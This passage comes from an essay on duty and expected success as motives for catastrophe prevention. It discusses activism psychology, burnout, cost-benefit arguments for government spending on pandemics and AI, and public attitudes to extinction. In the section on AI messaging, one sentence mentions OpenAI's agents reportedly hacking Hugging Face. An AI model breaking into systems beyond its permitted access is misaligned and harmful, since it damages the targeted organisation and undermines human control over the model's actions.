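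The philosopher Mara van der Lugt separates duty from success more sharply. Her essay *Pessimism* opens with the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that we can either be pessimistic and give up or be optimistic and perhaps make the world better. She rejects this choice. In her 2025 book *Hopeful Pessimism*, which is largely about climate activism, she asks people to work for change while expecting nothing from their efforts except "the knowledge that we have done what we are called upon to do".

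Daniel wants almost exactly that knowledge. But van der Lugt describes it as the only thing people may expect, not as their aim. An activist can expect nothing else and still think only about the people whose homes will flood.

New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness*, a review of the book, explains that van der Lugt's kind of hope is "value-oriented" rather than "future-oriented". It means committing to what is right, whatever happens. Like Flanigan, she cites the Warsaw ghetto uprising, which she considers justified by justice, dignity and solidarity, "if not victory". So she does not think the duty to act depends on a chance of success.

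Her argument about the climate is less radical. She says that even after the world has passed points of no return, people will still have a duty "to prevent what suffering we can". That duty depends on a chance of success at limiting the damage, which people would not have after failing to prevent extinction.

First Things' *Hope Without God?* calls hopeful pessimism "a confusing lexical cul-de-sac". The critic suspects that some activists don't really believe their own gloomy rhetoric, in which case they have ordinary hope and are not pessimists. He also accuses van der Lugt of treating hope and optimism as the same thing. That seems unfair, since according to New Humanist she thinks people can hope without expecting to win. But it is reasonable to ask why commitment to a value counts as hope if it involves no view about the future. Calling it "commitment" or "loyalty" would be clearer and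 would not change her claim about duty.

In *Perpetual Struggle*, Norlock (2018) argues that people have a duty to resist evils even if they are certain that their efforts "will eventually fail". Following the philosopher Claudia Card, she defines *evils* as foreseeable and intolerable harms that people culpably cause, such as genocide and unjust war. Norlock thinks that evils will always recur, because every generation has a will of its own and must learn the old lessons again, whereas John Rawls thought that they could eventually disappear if societies became just.

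She compares this work to housekeeping. People know that clean dishes will get dirty again, but they still see a point in washing them. She rejects the objection that this makes activists like Sisyphus, whose stone always rolls back down the hill. She replies that there is no hill, and that activists go wrong only if they imagine a summit where the work would be finished.

Norlock's campaigners can't expect permanent success, but in her examples they can do some good for a while. She has therefore not shown that people must continue work that achieves nothing even in the short term. Her argument suits pandemic preparedness, where stockpiles expire and each new government has to learn why it needs them. It suits a last attempt to prevent extinction less well, because failure would leave nobody to try again.

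People may also despair because they expected too much of themselves. In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Worley (2026) describes deciding at 19 to save the world from superintelligent AI and giving up 25 years later. He still thinks that many people acting together can save it, and he continues to write and to contact elected representatives. He still wants people to be rescued, which is the motive Greaves and colleagues call benevolent, but he no longer wants to be the one who rescues them.

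A reader of Worley's post, Vladimir Nesov, added that if nothing he can do matters, it doesn't matter if he gives up either, so he might as well keep taking steps in the right direction. That is a good reason to write an occasional letter to a politician, but not to spend a career on something hopeless, as Nesov recognises when he distinguishes full-time work from background work. If Ruth became convinced that nothing could stop a catastrophe due in ten years, she could spend her time on the vaccination programme instead, which could still give 40 people most of those years.

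## What moves people to join and stay

Ruth would leave a campaign she knew could not succeed, while Daniel might stay. Psychologists have looked for a similar difference among real activists by asking them whether they feel they ought to act and whether they expect their action to work. Most of this research is about protests against things like health cuts, police violence and authoritarian governments. Of the groups studied, climate activists are the most similar to people who work on global catastrophes.

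### Obligation and the belief in success

Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) combined results from 403 samples with 123,707 participants. They compared four motives for *collective action*, or acting on behalf of a group to improve its situation, for example by marching or signing a petition. The motives were identification with the group, a sense of injustice, morality, and *efficacy*, the belief that the group can achieve its goals by acting together.

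They measured how closely each motive went with action by a correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Their online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, gives these averages for morality and efficacy:

| | Morality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to act | 0.36 (73 results) | 0.40 (183 results) |
| Behaviour | 0.35 (10 results) | 0.24 (48 results) |
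| Studies that allow conclusions about causes | 0.44 (8 results) | 0.40 (7 results) |

Efficacy predicts what people say they will do about as well as morality does, but it seems to predict their actual behaviour less well. This is only thin evidence for Daniel's side of the argument. There are only ten results for morality and behaviour, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.46, which overlaps with the range for efficacy, 0.18 to 0.30. The behaviour results also include people's own reports of past protests, and someone who marched last year may feel obliged to march because she did so before. In the few studies that can separate cause from effect, the two motives look equally strong. Almost all the research on morality comes from Western countries, with only four results from elsewhere.

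According to *Social movements and collective behavior*, a later review, the morality figures combine moral obligation with *moral conviction*, a strong belief that something is right or wrong. A person can be convinced that nuclear weapons are wrong without feeling obliged to do anything about them.

Sabucedo, Dono and colleagues (2018), in *The Importance of Protesters’ Morals*, measured obligation separately. They define it as a motivation to live up to one's moral expectations of oneself, and they trace the idea to Kant. Their questionnaire has one item for each of five elements: a sense of obligation, acting by one's own choice, satisfaction at having acted, discomfort at not having acted, and willingness to make sacrifices. This is the closest psychologists have come to measuring Daniel's motive, although someone thinking only about what she owed other people could also score high.

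In one study by Sabucedo and colleagues, 622 Spanish adults read about cuts to the public health system and said how willing they were to protest. The researchers calculated how strongly each motive predicted that willingness when the others were held constant. On a standardised scale, obligation scored 0.31 and efficacy only 0.08. Identification with the movement against the cuts scored 0.34, and moral conviction added nothing to the prediction.

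They then interviewed 191 marchers and 216 people nearby who were not marching at the 2017 May Day demonstration in Madrid. Each extra point on the obligation scale multiplied the odds of marching by about 2.5, compared with 1.4 for each point on the efficacy scale. This is better evidence than a stated intention, but it is still only a correlation. Marchers may say they feel obliged to march because it explains why they are there. May Day is also a yearly ritual, as Sabucedo and colleagues point out, so the chance of success may matter less there than in a campaign to change a law.

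### Whether obligation replaces hope

The same people often act both from duty and because they expect to win. In the data that Agostini and van Zomeren collected, people who scored higher on morality also tended to believe more strongly that collective action works. When the analysis controlled for this belief and for the sense of injustice, the direct link between morality and action fell from 0.39 to 0.17.

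Researchers disagree about why feeling obliged to act and believing that action will work go together. In a 2012 study of Spanish students, Vilas and Sabucedo treated belief in success as one of the things that make people feel obliged to act. This makes sense if people think they have no duty to attempt the impossible. Sabucedo's group later proposed a different model in *Axiological-Identitary Collective Action Model (AICAM)*, in which identifying with a group leads people both to feel obliged and to believe that action will work, without either having to cause the other. A survey that questions people only once cannot show which model is right.

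In an experiment reported in *A fight against all odds?*, Dono, Ayanian and Tausch (2025) gave 443 people in the UK invented news articles that described climate protests as either politically effective or ineffective. The articles changed what participants believed about the protests but had no direct effect on how willing they were to join. Reports of success did make them more willing indirectly, by persuading them that action would strengthen the movement. But such reports could also make them feel less obliged to act, especially if they did not identify strongly with the climate movement.

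These people may have cared about duty, but caring about results could have the same effect. Parfit's fifth rescuer, whom the other four do not need, has less reason to go once she hears that the rescue is going well. Someone who reads that climate protests are succeeding may similarly think that the protesters can manage without her.

Psychologists distinguish *political efficacy*, the belief that the movement will achieve its goals, from *participative efficacy*, the belief that one's own effort adds something. Ruth's decision depends on participative efficacy, so studies that compare obligation only with political efficacy are not comparing people like Daniel with people like Ruth.

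### Acting in the face of punishment

For *Resistance in Repressive Contexts*, Ayanian, Tausch and colleagues (2020) surveyed 852 people in Russia, Ukraine, Hong Kong and Turkey, in settings where protest was dangerous. They measured how strongly people believed that protest would achieve its political goals and that it would strengthen the movement. The 296 respondents in Turkey were university students, most of whom were not regular protesters. These students thought protesters were very likely to be injured or detained, and they were more confident that protest would strengthen the movement than that it would achieve its goals.

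Across the four places, people who felt obliged to protest were more likely to intend to do so (standardised coefficient 0.30), but political efficacy did not predict intention once the other motives were taken into account. The sense of obligation was stronger among people who identified with the movement (0.35), believed that their own contribution mattered (0.19) or were outraged by how the authorities treated protesters (0.16). People who thought that protest would build the movement were also more willing to take part.

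So these protesters didn't need much hope of winning soon, but they still cared about results. Many seem to have hoped for a nearer goal, such as a stronger opposition that could win later. Their sense of obligation also depended partly on thinking they could contribute. Daniel would say he had to act no matter how much difference he made, but few of the protesters may have felt that way.

Ayanian, Adra and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions*, describe a more extreme case. Vollhardt and Kogan analysed the testimonies of Holocaust survivors who had joined the armed resistance, some of them in ghetto undergrounds. The survivors had wanted to harm the enemy in any way they could, keep their dignity and fight for freedom, even if they might not live to see it. They did not describe their actions as ineffective. Resisters like these may have judged success by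 aims they could still achieve, even though philosophers use the Warsaw ghetto uprising as an example of resistance without hope of success.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Collective action against corruption in Western and non-Western countries* concludes that believing one can change the situation is "not always necessary", and that this belief matters more in some cultures than in others. Moral obligation was the better predictor in every culture studied.

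This evidence supports the claim that people can be willing to act when they do not expect to win, but it does not show that obligation alone is enough. The surveys in repressive countries measured intentions, and nobody followed the participants to see who protested or who was still protesting five years later.

### Why activists keep going

People who have campaigned for years may have different motives from those who are deciding whether to start. In *A Unique Motivational Profile for Activists?*, Pliskin, Wermser and colleagues (2025) report a survey from the 2015 protests against police violence in the United States. It covered 407 activists and 398 sympathisers, few of whom had demonstrated in the past year. In both groups, believing that the movement could succeed predicted willingness to act. Having many activist friends who often invited them to take part, which the paper calls *embeddedness*,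 also predicted willingness among activists, but not clearly among sympathisers.

The same researchers surveyed 99 Jewish Israelis who opposed the occupation of the Palestinian territories. These people had been active for 11 years on average and had achieved little. They rated their group's chances at 3.4 out of 7 and the strength of their moral convictions at 6.5. Embeddedness predicted how willing they were to continue, but neither of these ratings did.

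This is weak evidence against the idea that conscience keeps people involved, because the study could hardly have detected such an effect. Nearly all the activists had very strong convictions, so there was little variation to explain why some were more willing than others. In the same way, height might not predict who scores most among professional basketball players. The questions also measured conviction rather than obligation, and did so unreliably in this sample. The result for friendship is uncertain too, since people who go to more protests will make more activist friends and get more invitations.

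A survey of current activists also misses the people who gave up. Even large surveys have this problem, including the one in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (2026). The researchers invited about 160,000 subscribers to the British mailing list of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for disruptive protests, and received 1,375 usable replies, fewer than one for every hundred invitations. People who had lost hope or were exhausted may have been especially unlikely to reply.

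In *Remaining in or leaving climate activism*, Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues avoided part of this problem by interviewing both former and current members of Extinction Rebellion, 26 people in all. The factors that helped people stay or pushed them to leave fell under three themes: the group's organisation and social life, whether the activism seemed to be working, and burnout. So even in a movement with a strong sense of duty, beliefs about results affected whether people stayed, though they need not have been hoping for complete success.

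The group can also help members live with bad news. In another interview study, *Climate Activism and Coping With Eco-Emotions*, Eklöf, Vestergren and Klöckner found that Extinction Rebellion in Sweden supported people with painful feelings about the climate by treating those feelings as reasonable. Twenty-six interviews, or a few dozen, can show that something matters to some activists, but not how common that is.

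### Heroic responsibility

None of these studies is about people who work on pandemics, asteroids or AI. However, some people who campaign on AI have written about their own motives, and several say they came to feel personally responsible for whether the world survives, which they describe as a danger.

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, she writes that she often gets angry with herself for not persuading more people to stop building superintelligence. She calls this anger "a delusion of omnipotence", though it feels like compassion and duty, because it rests on the belief that she could save everyone if she tried harder. With that belief, each day that the danger remains feels like her own failure. She finds relief in remembering that the threat is not her fault and that everyone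 could die even if she does her best. Usually she cries, and then she feels able to go on calmly.

She could be describing the consolation Daniel is looking for, but her motive is different. She says she acts to protect people who don't know they are in danger, not to earn a medal. When a reader compared her view to Kant's, she apparently replied, "I think of myself as a utilitarian, actually". So someone can care mainly about results and still be relieved to accept that she doesn't control them.

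People in AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, call the opposite attitude *heroic responsibility*. The phrase comes from a novel by Yudkowsky and means treating it as your own job to make sure that a problem gets solved, whoever else is supposed to be in charge. One attraction of this view is that an official who holds it will not only send a warning about a vaccine shortage but also want to know whether anyone acted on it.

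A sense of responsibility can also exhaust people. In *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a writer who often adopts this attitude says that its record nevertheless "seems quite bad", partly because people take on more than they can handle. A comment on *My model of EA burnout* suggests that burnout often comes from a mismatch between responsibility and power. The more responsible someone feels for an outcome, the more power she needs to keep her efforts from seeming pointless. On this account, feeling responsible is most dangerous when the problem is enormous and the person has little influence over it, as is usual for someone working on a global catastrophe.

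*If you are too stressed walk away from the front lines* similarly says that many people in effective altruism feel as if they must save the world alone, and that to be useful they need an accurate sense of their own influence. That feeling can be very inaccurate, as in the invented campaign, where Daniel has only a tiny chance of making the difference. Ruth's arithmetic can look cold, but it gives a campaigner good reason not to blame herself.

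These accounts show that some committed people have suffered in this way, but not how many, or whether heroic responsibility caused it. People who write about burnout online are not a random sample, and long hours, bad managers or fear of the catastrophe itself could exhaust someone who felt no special responsibility for preventing it.

### Sustaining effort or wearing it out

Daniel's motive plausibly helps people persist. Someone who works on an unlikely catastrophe may spend a whole career without learning whether she has made any difference. If she needs to see results, she will have little to keep her going, but she can know each week whether she has tried. The studies of obligation fit this idea, because people who felt obliged were willing to protest even where their belief in political success made no difference. But willingness to join the next protest is very different from working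 for 20 years on something that may never happen.

It is also plausible that the motive wears people out, and the same questionnaire provides part of the evidence. Sabucedo and colleagues measure obligation by five elements, including discomfort at failing to act and satisfaction at having acted, which resembles the warm glow that economists have found in donors. Guilt may therefore be part of what moves people. It could get someone to a march and still exhaust her if she felt it every day for ten years. Only a study that followed people over time could show whether those who join out of guilt leave sooner than those who join for the satisfaction.

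The research shows even less about token effort, because these studies measure whether people took part or said they would, not whether their actions were useful. Someone who marched on May Day only to be able to say that she had would count as a success for the theory of moral obligation, but also as an example of the fault that Yudkowsky described in *Trying to Try*. Elmore thinks this can happen because people who can't bear how a problem makes them feel about themselves confuse their ways of coping with what needs to be done. For example, a frightened campaigner who is sure she has only three years left might pin her hopes on a viral video because the slow work of building a local group wouldn't calm her.

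Whether Daniel becomes exhausted may depend largely on what he feels responsible for. The writers who describe exhaustion mostly felt responsible for the *outcome*, which they could not control. Daniel wants to answer only for his effort, which in principle protects him better. But if his standard of effort has no limit, he will never have done enough, and he will be as unhappy as someone who blames himself for the pandemic. If he decides that his utmost is 40 hours a week of the most useful work he can find, he can go home on Friday knowing that he has done it. He would also be wise to make friends at work, because the evidence that colleagues help people stay is at least as good as the evidence that private resolve does.

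## Which reasons to give governments and voters

Friends at work may keep Daniel in his job, but the job is to persuade a finance minister to spend money on pandemics, and his own reason for doing it, to keep a clean moral record, will be no use to her. He can spend his evenings on that if he likes. She is spending taxpayers' money and needs a reason she can give them, and most taxpayers don't care whether Daniel's record is clean.

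Ruth's reason looks more promising, since taxpayers want to stay alive. But many people who reason as she does also count everyone who might live in the future, and a minister who did the same would have to defend some very unpopular policies.

### What the far future would justify

*Longtermists*, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many good lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify far too much sacrifice. If 10¹⁵ people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth a billion lives. A government that accepted the argument would lower the risk even if it had to halve everyone's income.

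A government could pay scientists large salaries to stop working on any technology that carried the slightest risk. It could build underground colonies, permanently cut off from the rest of the world, and train the residents to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it.

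They conclude that advocates should offer governments a different argument, which assumes only that people alive today matter.

### The cost-benefit calculation

*Cost-benefit analysis* puts a money value on a policy's benefits and compares the total with its costs. American agencies have had to do this for major regulations since the Reagan administration, so advocates would be asking them to apply a familiar method to a new subject.

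Agencies put a dollar value on safety by finding out what people will pay for it. They can ask people, or observe how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The *value of a statistical life* is then $7 million. This figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in return for certain death.

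Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Risk over 100 years from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war | 10%, 3% and 5%, or about 17% together |
| Risk over ten years, if it stays constant | 1.85% |
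| An American's chance of dying if a catastrophe happens | at least 5 in 9 |
| Reduction in the ten-year risk from a package of measures | 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives saved, in expectation | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | $400 billion |

The package includes prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, a network to monitor waterways and sewage for new pathogens, measures against accidental nuclear war, and research on AI safety. Its benefits are more than 1.5 times its costs. About 80% of the benefits, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

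Most of the inputs are deliberately cautious. The itemised costs come to only $320 billion. The value of a statistical life, $7 million, is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's 2021 range, and the department's main value was $11.8 million. The discount rate, which makes benefits count for less the later they arrive, is the highest that the government's guidance recommended. With a 3% rate, the higher value of a life, and the 0.5 percentage point reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the package is worth about $8 trillion, 20 times its cost.

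### How secure the figures are

The weakest input is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment makes the claim clearer but gives little evidence for it.

A reduction of 0.1 percentage points sounds achievable, since it is only about a twentieth of the ten-year risk. But more than half of that risk comes from Ord's figure for AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no such figure is reliable enough for policy. If the total risk were a tenth as large and the package removed the same fraction of it, the benefits would fall to about $65 billion on the cautious assumptions, far below the cost, and to about $800 billion on the more generous ones. Officials could then justify approving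 or rejecting the package by choosing their assumptions.

The case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it can rely on experience and doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, its annual risk is 1%, and lowering that to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, while the pandemic measures in the package would cost about $30 billion a year.

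When the authors posted the chapter online, Ord welcomed the project but doubted that it justified the whole package, because a package can be worthwhile on average and still include a lot of waste. If half of the money bought $600 billion of benefits and the other half bought $46 billion, a government should fund only the first half. He also pointed out that the argument is much weaker for smaller countries. Britain has a fifth of America's population, and by his estimate its government values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same package would be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain.

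Thornley replied that most of the measures would probably pass on less cautious assumptions, and that countries could share the costs. Ord answered that agreements to share costs are notoriously hard to reach, even when everyone would gain. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a success. The United States had good reason to protect the ozone layer even if no other country did, and better reason if others joined. The same may be true of the American pandemic measures, but a small country that gains little by acting alone has a reason to wait for the others.

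*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a further obstacle. People who come to think extinction is more likely become more impatient, because they are less sure that they will be alive to enjoy later benefits. This makes long-term investments less attractive to them, including investments in preventing extinction. The effect is small at Ord's estimates. A 1.85% chance of not surviving the decade reduces the value of a benefit ten years away by about 2%, whereas the 7% discount rate halves it. The effect would matter much more to someone who thought the chance was 50%.

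### What citizens will pay for moral reasons

A cost-benefit analysis can also include moral concerns. *Altruistic willingness to pay* is the amount citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, for example to protect a wilderness they will never visit. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that agencies should count it, and some already have. In 2010, when the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do.

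Shulman and Thornley apply the idea to refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But if Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, their government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

Longtermists may try to persuade citizens to care more about the future, and the justified budget would rise if they succeeded. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not press governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. One reason is respect for other people's preferences. Another is that voters who suspect longtermists of planning to impose heavy burdens may exclude them from politics, which would leave present and future people worse off.

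By the same logic, even Daniel's motive could justify a little spending. Someone who would pay $5 so that her country had at least tried adds as much to the total as someone who would pay $5 so that people survive. But the first person might be just as satisfied with a refuge that didn't work, so officials who counted her $5 would still have to find out whether the refuge could keep anyone alive.

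### Ord's five foundations

Ord disagrees that moral arguments about the future must demand too much, replying that under many moral views, it is especially bad for a generation to bring humanity to an end, and that these views need not require vast sacrifices. A person can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to what a state may take from some people to benefit others. Ord's own proposals are moderate. In *The Precipice* he suggested that the world spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream, and perhaps 1% of its income in the longer term.

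Thornley answered that a government can't use these views to decide when to stop spending, because they don't specify how much a measure must lower the risk per billion dollars to be worth funding. He is right that a finance ministry needs such a figure, but a consideration can be a good reason for a policy without determining its budget. Ord gives the ending of slavery as an example of moral leadership, and thinks that elected politicians may act on ideals as well as on their voters' interests.

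*Ethics of existential risk*, an online reference entry, summarises five "moral foundations" that Ord offers for protecting humanity. Two of them, the *future* and the *present*, are plainly about outcomes. Extinction would destroy everything people might otherwise have achieved and enjoyed, and it would kill everyone now alive, many of them painfully.

A third foundation, *cosmic significance*, is also mainly about outcomes. Humans may be the only beings who can understand the universe and respond to reasons, so their extinction might end the only chance of making the universe more just. Ord describes this as a responsibility, but anyone could value the good that would be lost, regardless of who protected it.

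A different foundation concerns the past. Edmund Burke, the 18th-century politician and writer, described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Each generation inherits art, science and wealth from earlier ones and, on this view, owes it to them to pass these on. This duty is agent-relative because it requires the living not to be the ones who fail to pass on the inheritance.

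The remaining foundation, *civilizational virtues*, is the closest to Daniel's motive because it is about what kind of people we are. Ord treats humanity as if it had a character and says that neglecting these dangers shows "a staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom".

The moral reasons a government acts on can affect what it funds. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that such a war would permanently destroy humanity's potential at 0.1%. A government that cares about people alive today therefore has strong reason to work on nuclear war, while one that cared only about the far future would move some of the money for that work to AI and pandemics.

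Ord also doubted that cost-benefit arguments would win much support. He thought they have some influence on civil servants, who have to apply such tests, but little on politicians and voters, many of whom find them boring or even repellent. Thornley explained that he and Shulman were proposing a test for which measures to fund, and that advocates could use other arguments to get those measures adopted. Whether it is honest to offer reasons other than one's own is a separate question. Moral arguments do reach some officials. According to 80,000 Hours, the UN Secretary-General's plan for his second term, *Our Common Agenda*, refers extensively to *The Precipice*.

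### Whether a state can do its utmost

A public version of "I did all I could" is that our generation must not fail in its duty. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord asks what "only our generation or our children's generation" can do to protect humanity. Speaking of a whole generation removes some of what is wrong with Daniel's reason, because the people whose record is at stake are now the people who pay. They also owe the duty to someone else, so a voter can accept it without caring about anyone's record.

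However, a government can satisfy a lax standard of effort even more easily than Daniel can. It can appoint a commission and publish a strategy without buying any masks. A strict standard, such as a promise to do its utmost, sets no limit on how much it should spend. What citizens can reasonably ask of a state depends on what else they need from it, including schools, hospitals and protection from other dangers. A minister who weighs all of these is already doing something close to cost-benefit analysis.

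Precautionary principles are another way to justify strong action without a precise estimate of the risk. Under the mildest ones, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is uncertain. Shulman and Thornley could accept this, since their own estimates are uncertain and they want governments to act on them.

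Stronger versions of the precautionary principle give catastrophes special priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) mentions a *lexical* precautionary principle as an alternative to expected value. Under a simple principle of this kind, a government would choose whatever made catastrophe least likely and consider other benefits only to break ties. It would have to close every hospital if doing so lowered the risk by one in a trillion, so this principle demands even more than the longtermist argument does.

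It also gives poor guidance when precautions carry risks of their own. Studying dangerous viruses may help scientists prepare vaccines, but a virus could escape from the laboratory. If both funding the research and banning it could lead to a catastrophe, a government still has to estimate which is more likely to cause one.

Even a safe precaution has to be funded. In an example with invented numbers, Shulman and Thornley suppose that an engineered virus has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation or causing extinction. The overall risk is therefore 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and monitoring sewage would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

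They use this example to argue that a government that already funded every measure that passed a cost-benefit test would gain little by adopting a full longtermist policy. The example is also a good argument against putting the utmost effort into a single danger. A third measure that halved the virus risk again would remove only an eighth of a point, and the same money might do far more to prevent a nuclear war. The people who would die in that war have as strong a claim on the state as those who would die in a pandemic.

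### How people judge extinction

Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because people could recover from the first. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, confirmed this with 1,251 British participants. They changed the first catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people, and randomly assigned participants to several versions of the question. The table covers those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, and shows how many of them thought the difference between 80% and 100% was the greater one. It also gives results for a second sample of 855 Americans.

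| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A long and wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |

The zebra version suggests that when the victims are human, people think mostly about the deaths. When reminded of the lost future, many also care about that. This supports Ord's view that arguments about the lost future can have popular appeal. But no government can promise a wonderful future, and people who think extinction is uniquely bad may still prefer to spend public money on something else.

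Coleman and colleagues examined those priorities directly in five studies with 2,147 participants, carried out between 2022 and 2024. In one, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". In another, 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues. On average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. A poll that asks about one danger on its own can therefore greatly exaggerate how much voters would give up to prevent it.

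These participants did not think extinction was very unlikely. The median American estimate was a 5% chance within 100 years, but the median answer for how high the chance would have to be before prevention should be the top priority was 30%. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%.

The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they asked half of the participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority, before asking the same question about extinction. Comparing the two disasters lowered the median chance of extinction that people required from 20% to 9.5%. Yet when participants had to divide resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare, those who had made the comparison gave extinction no more priority than the other half did.

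In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected values. Most learned the method, but they gave extinction no higher priority either. Their median estimate of its likelihood was 5%, lower than the untrained group's 12%. So teaching voters to reason like Ruth may not change how they vote. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, but say it's also possible that participants couldn't apply the lesson to extinction, or already reasoned that way.

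Duty seems to make sense to people as a reason. When the researchers asked why extinction would be bad, participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. This suggests the collective version of Daniel's reason would not sound strange to voters. None of these experiments tested whether appealing to duty would raise support for spending.

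### Messages about AI

Campaigners on AI disagree about whether to talk about extinction at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise against it when addressing the general public. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

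The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and engage more with problems they can relate to their own lives. The survey did not test these explanations. It shows only which messages people prefer to others, so a message that came last could still persuade someone. It also measured what people found compelling, not whether anyone later signed a petition. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI. Their focus groups give some reason for caution about the winning theme, since participants worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter.

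Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested another worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already does. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. In two of the experiments, the headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and people remained more concerned about these harms than about extinction.

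These results are compatible with those of Trippenbach and colleagues, since extinction can be the least popular message and still make people somewhat more concerned about extinction, without harming other causes. Advocates may also be able to combine present problems with future catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants recorded their reactions as they listened. The most effective story began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the recent hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and only then turned to future catastrophe. It worked with both conservatives and liberals, though focus groups are too small to show how large the effect would be among voters.

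Arguments for taking the danger seriously may not change many minds. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal survey, arguments for AI risk pushed people's estimates up only slightly more than down.

Voters may support a policy without sharing its advocates' reasons. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). They preferred mandatory safety standards for AI to no regulation by 78% to 8%, a choice voters could make out of concern about jobs, children or extinction. They also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%. MIRI, which wants governments to prohibit superhuman AI, therefore has to persuade many people who already favour regulation.

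## How motives shape what advocates say and do

Most voters prefer safety standards for AI to a ban, so MIRI can either keep asking for the ban it believes in or help pass standards it considers too weak. Ruth would want to know which option does more to prevent a catastrophe. Daniel might care more about never having endorsed a law he thought was useless.

In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (published in 1919), Max Weber described two ways of making such choices. Someone who follows an *ethic of conviction* ("ethic of ultimate ends" in the standard English translation) does what he thinks is right and leaves the results to God or other people. Someone who follows an *ethic of responsibility* answers for the results he could have foreseen.

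Weber's example of someone who acts from conviction is a revolutionary trade unionist. You can prove to him that his action will strengthen his opponents and leave workers more oppressed, but it will make no impression on him. If things go badly, he will blame the world or other people's stupidity, because he feels responsible only for keeping "the flame of pure intentions" alight. The responsible politician expects people to have ordinary failings and plans for them, so he can't use those failings as an excuse afterwards.

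The two ethics can conflict even over telling the truth. After Germany lost the First World War, some Germans thought honesty required publishing the documents that made their country look worst. Weber thought this one-sided publication would stir up passions and obscure the truth, and that only an impartial investigation of every side could establish it.

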